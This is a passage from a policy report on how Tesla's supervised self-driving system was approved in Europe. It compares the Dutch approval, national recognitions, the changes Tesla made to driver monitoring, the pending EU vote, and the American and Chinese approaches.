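Carmakers' best evidence for hands-free driving is the fka project, in which drivers of hands-free cars did as well as drivers of hands-on cars. But only the hands-free cars monitored the driver's eyes, and Regulation No. 171 requires eye monitoring in both. UNECE therefore had to decide whether a hands-on rule adds anything when the car already monitors the driver's eyes. The Swedish experiments come closest to testing this, but they were too small to answer the question.

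Carmakers also argue that the systems prevent crashes by making fewer mistakes than people do. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, largely agreed about Tesla's system. It reported that the system often made safer decisions than a human driver and reacted faster in many situations. It also saw significant potential to reduce crashes caused by human error, because the driver's role could shrink for long periods.

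Yet the same agency calls monitoring and intervention by the driver the system's "primary means of risk management". Drivers who have less to do make fewer mistakes themselves, but the evidence on vigilance suggests they also miss more of the car's mistakes. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the car errs, and neither supporters nor opponents have a reliable figure for that.

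### The Dutch approval

In Europe, an authority must approve a car's systems before they go on sale. RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026, after more than a year and a half of testing. According to RDW, drivers don't have to keep their hands on the wheel, but their hands must be available to take over immediately. Sensors track the driver's eyes and detect whether their hands are available. Drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention temporarily lose access to the system.

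RDW points out that hands-free driving was not new. BMW and Ford already had European approvals for it, but only on motorways. Tesla's system also works on city streets and on two-way country roads, where it can overtake. ETSC told RDW in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system's functions appeared to go beyond even the 02 series.

RDW could approve it anyway because Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law lets an authority exempt new technology from rules that don't fit it. The manufacturer must show that the technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require. Traficom lists three main departures in Tesla's case:

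- The driver doesn't have to take part physically in driving, even away from motorways.
- The car may set its speed by the surrounding traffic when it is unsure of the speed limit.
- The software works as a single unit, whereas the rules assume separate functions for tasks such as lane keeping and speed control.

Drivers in the Netherlands must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on, according to Popa. This should reduce confusion about who is in charge, but instructions did not prevent the crashes on the Swedish test track.

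### RDW's evidence

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* followed a debate in the Dutch parliament on 16 June. RDW had carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads, and had used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. It compared test cars with the system to recent Teslas without it.

When RDW announced the approval, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict monitoring. In June it described the system as "at least as safe". The exemption requires only this weaker claim, which is also easier to defend. But even a careful comparison with test cars can't show how ordinary owners will supervise the system after six months, when it has become familiar.

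Outsiders can't check the comparison. Popa reports that the assessment has been confidential since 2024 at Tesla's request, and RDW says manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. According to ETSC (2026), Reuters reported on 15 June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. RDW says it verified how Tesla collected its data, had its own experts review the statistics, and did not rely on Tesla alone.

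RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It didn't define "relevant". Even if the phrase covers every serious crash, 24 million kilometres is a short record. At the rate Tesla has reported for Autopilot in the United States, one crash per 11.4 million kilometres, we would expect about two crashes over that distance, with a 12% chance of none (e⁻²·¹ ≈ 0.12). Fatal crashes are too rare for us to learn much about them from this record.

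The distance also averages only about 600 kilometres per car, over little more than two months. Some drivers in the Volvo field study took weeks to start doing other things behind the wheel. ETSC asked transport ministers how anyone had shown that overreliance would stay under control "over months of ordinary use", and the Dutch figures came too early to show this. However, RDW has made Tesla report on the system monthly instead of yearly, which should help the regulator notice if drivers' behaviour gets worse.

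### Which countries have accepted it

Other EU countries may recognise the Dutch approval before the EU as a whole decides. Estonia and Lithuania did so first, and Belgium and Denmark followed on 10 June. Slovenia recognised it on 8 September, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones discussion on Tesla's Autopilot*. Croatia, the Czech Republic, Latvia and Slovakia brought the total to nine by the time RDW approved the system's new name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

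ITHome's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制* lists ten countries besides the Netherlands in mid-November, after Finland had joined. Italy has since begun introducing the system, which makes eleven. Press counts differ mainly because they date from different weeks and only some include the Netherlands.

The countries did not all examine the system equally closely. Popa writes that the first five accepted the Dutch certificate without doing any tests themselves. ETSC reports that the Danish motorists' association FDM made its own assessment and found what it considered a serious error in how the system behaved. France began testing two cars in September, before deciding how to vote.

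### Finland's worry about a moving wheel

Traficom published its doubts in June, while it was still deciding. Many were about whether a driver could step in, which makes them more useful than a general complaint about inattention.

A driver whose hands are off the wheel has to take hold of it before steering, while watching the traffic and possibly while the wheel is turning. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped steering wheel, which could make this harder. Traficom was especially concerned about sudden mistakes by the system, and about slippery roads at higher speeds, where a car can become unstable within moments.

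A hand already on the wheel should help most in this kind of emergency. Traficom noted that Tesla warns in its manual of quick, unexpected manoeuvres and mistakes. The agency reasoned that because the system can react faster than a person, drivers have to anticipate its errors rather than wait for them. This is hard because supervising drivers tend to act later than people driving manually.

Traficom also examined overtaking on two-way roads with bends and hills, where speed limits in Finland range from 60 to 100 km/h. The system relies on cameras, so a bend or the crest of a hill can hide an oncoming car from both the system and the driver.

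Finland nevertheless recognised the approval in November. ITHome reports that the Finnish authority expected Tesla to make further improvements to keep drivers attentive before the EU approved the system.

### What Tesla had to change

The most open dispute was over speed. Drivers could originally set the system to go up to 50% over the limit it had detected. Tesla argued that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic, and that drivers needed a way to correct a misread sign. Sweden's transport administration said the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed the feature, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*.

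In a compromise with Germany, Tesla cut how far its driver-assistance system can be set to exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10%. UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* reports that the setting also returns to zero each time the car starts. The lower maximum gives a supervising driver more room to correct a mistake. In a 30 km/h zone, hard braking takes about 6 metres at the new maximum of 33 km/h, compared with about 11 metres at the old maximum of 45 km/h.

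On 16 November, RDW approved a second round of changes, which tightened the monitoring itself. Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa* and ITHome describe the main ones:

- The car warns an inattentive driver earlier.
- A driver who looks away while the car is carrying out a manoeuvre gets a full "strike", which counts towards losing the system.
- To raise the maximum speed above the one the car has chosen, the driver must confirm by scrolling a control on the steering wheel.
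- Above 130 km/h, the driver must hold the steering wheel.

RDW tested the update on a track and on public roads and found no unwanted effects. Tesla decides when to send it to cars.

The strike rule gives drivers a reason to watch manoeuvres they have neither commanded nor confirmed. But the penalty comes after a lapse, so it does more to make later manoeuvres safer than the one during which the lapse occurred.

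The 130 km/h threshold matches the one in UNECE's proposal for highway-like roads. It matters mostly in Germany, where parts of the motorway network have no speed limit, and Germany has not recognised the Dutch approval.

But the rule lets Tesla drivers take their hands off the wheel in town, where Mercedes and the 02 series both require a hand on it. Requiring a hand on the wheel above a set speed makes sense if the main danger is how far the car travels before the driver acts, while requiring it in town makes sense if the main danger is complex traffic. Both dangers are real, but no experiment has compared them, so the evidence doesn't show where a hand on the wheel is most useful.

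### The vote on 15 December

The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, made up of national experts, decides whether the approval will apply throughout the EU. It discussed the system in June and October without voting. TechCentral.ie reports that the committee next meets on 15 December 2026 and that the draft agenda lists the Dutch request "with possible vote".

Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Netherlands and the eleven countries that have followed it represent a little under 30%. Germany has said it will support approval, which would bring the total to 13 countries and about 47% of the population if the other twelve voted in favour. Tesla would still need the votes of some other large countries that have not introduced the system.

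The Danish road authority says that if the committee rejects the request, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, along with the national approvals based on it. If the committee agrees, the European Commission will have to adapt the general rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Every carmaker, not just Tesla, could then use those rules.

ETSC argues in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that an EU vote on exempting one product also becomes a decision about the future of assisted driving. The committee meets behind closed doors, and outside groups have no formal way to question it or comment. This objection applies whether or not the system is safe. UNECE allowed hands-free lane changes on motorways only after two rounds of amendments, with published drafts and recorded objections, whereas the EU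 could go further with a single vote on an exemption.

### The American approach

American carmakers don't need approval in advance. They certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a defect turns up later. Since no federal standard covers driver engagement in Level 2 cars, a carmaker can choose hands-on or hands-free operation, decide how long a driver may look away, and change either with a software update.

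The states regulate how people drive. Texting at the wheel is illegal in 49 of them, and more than half also forbid drivers to hold a phone. Few have had rules about keeping hands on the wheel. New York, for decades the best-known exception, required drivers to keep at least one hand on it. These laws apply to drivers and don't require cars to enforce them, so a car may allow behavior that its driver can be fined for.

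Tesla has used this freedom to relax its monitoring. American drivers using Full Self-Driving have been able to keep their hands off the wheel at any speed since Tesla switched to monitoring them by cabin camera in 2024, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. More recently, Tesla has made its reminders to drivers less frequent.

In November 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders that within a month or two the company would in effect let drivers text while using the system. A month later, when an owner asked whether the latest version allowed it, he replied that it depended on the surrounding traffic. NHTSA later asked Tesla to explain that post and other marketing claims as part of its investigation of crashes in poor visibility.

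The idea behind Musk's answer is reasonable, because a driver in a slow motorway queue probably needs to look up less often than one passing a school, and a fixed time limit is the same for both. But the car would have to judge when the road is quiet enough, and the driver is there because the car sometimes misjudges the road.

Tesla's system monitors drivers more strictly in Europe than in the United States, using the same camera. The Star's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026) reports that the Dutch regulator, RDW, must also check significant software updates before Tesla releases them. One Dutch owner told the paper that the monitoring was "strict, but supple". American experience with the system is therefore only a rough guide to what will happen in Europe, and RDW warns that the two versions are not comparable.

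### China's position

China has more at stake than most countries. *UN adopts first global standard for automated driving as China expands role* (Zhang, 2026) reports that cars with combined driver assistance, the Chinese term for Level 2, made up 70% of new passenger cars sold there in 2026. China's representative told UNECE's working party in January that the country was following Regulation No. 171 closely while developing a national standard. That explains the request for safety evidence, since China would otherwise be copying rules that UNECE had already changed twice.

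China has been more willing to commit to international rules for higher levels of automation. It helped write the global regulation on self-driving cars adopted in June. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the industry ministry is preparing mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4, with stronger requirements for training and informing users to prevent misuse.

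### The rules side by side

The table compares UNECE's rules with the conditions for Tesla's system in Europe and with American federal rules.

| | UN Regulation No. 171 | Tesla's system under the Dutch approval | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 2024: on the wheel everywhere. 2025: may be off on motorways. 02 series: the same, including while the car changes lanes by itself | May be off but must be available; on the wheel above 130 km/h after the November update | No requirement |
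| Eyes | Car must monitor gaze and issue eyes-on requests | Car monitors gaze; earlier warnings after the November update | No requirement |
| Approval of manoeuvres | 2024: driver commands or confirms. 2025: car may start lane changes on motorways if hands are on. 02 series: car may start manoeuvres on all roads, with hands on except on motorways | Car may start them; looking away during one earns a full strike after the November update | No requirement |
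| Lockout | For the rest of the trip, once inattention has made the car start to stop itself more than once (2024 text) | Temporary, after repeated inattention | No requirement |
| Crash reporting | Manufacturer reports to the approval authority; authorities can share incident reports | Monthly reports to RDW | Carmakers must report serious crashes to NHTSA |

The United States is the most permissive in every row but the last. No central agency in Europe collects reports of these crashes, so ETSC describes Europe as "driving blind" compared with the United States. That is a little harsh, because approval authorities can exchange information on incidents through a shared database. UNECE's members adopted the guidance for this exchange by 41 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171*. When a Swiss representative asked who would monitor Tesla's system in countries that had recognised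 the Dutch approval, RDW said it would contact the authorities there if a problem arose.

However, manufacturers send these reports to the authorities that approved their products, and the public doesn't see them. Europe also has no equivalent of the NTSB. If a crash like the two Ford crashes the NTSB investigated happened in Belgium or Italy, it is unclear who would lead a technical investigation or whether RDW would have to publish what it learned.
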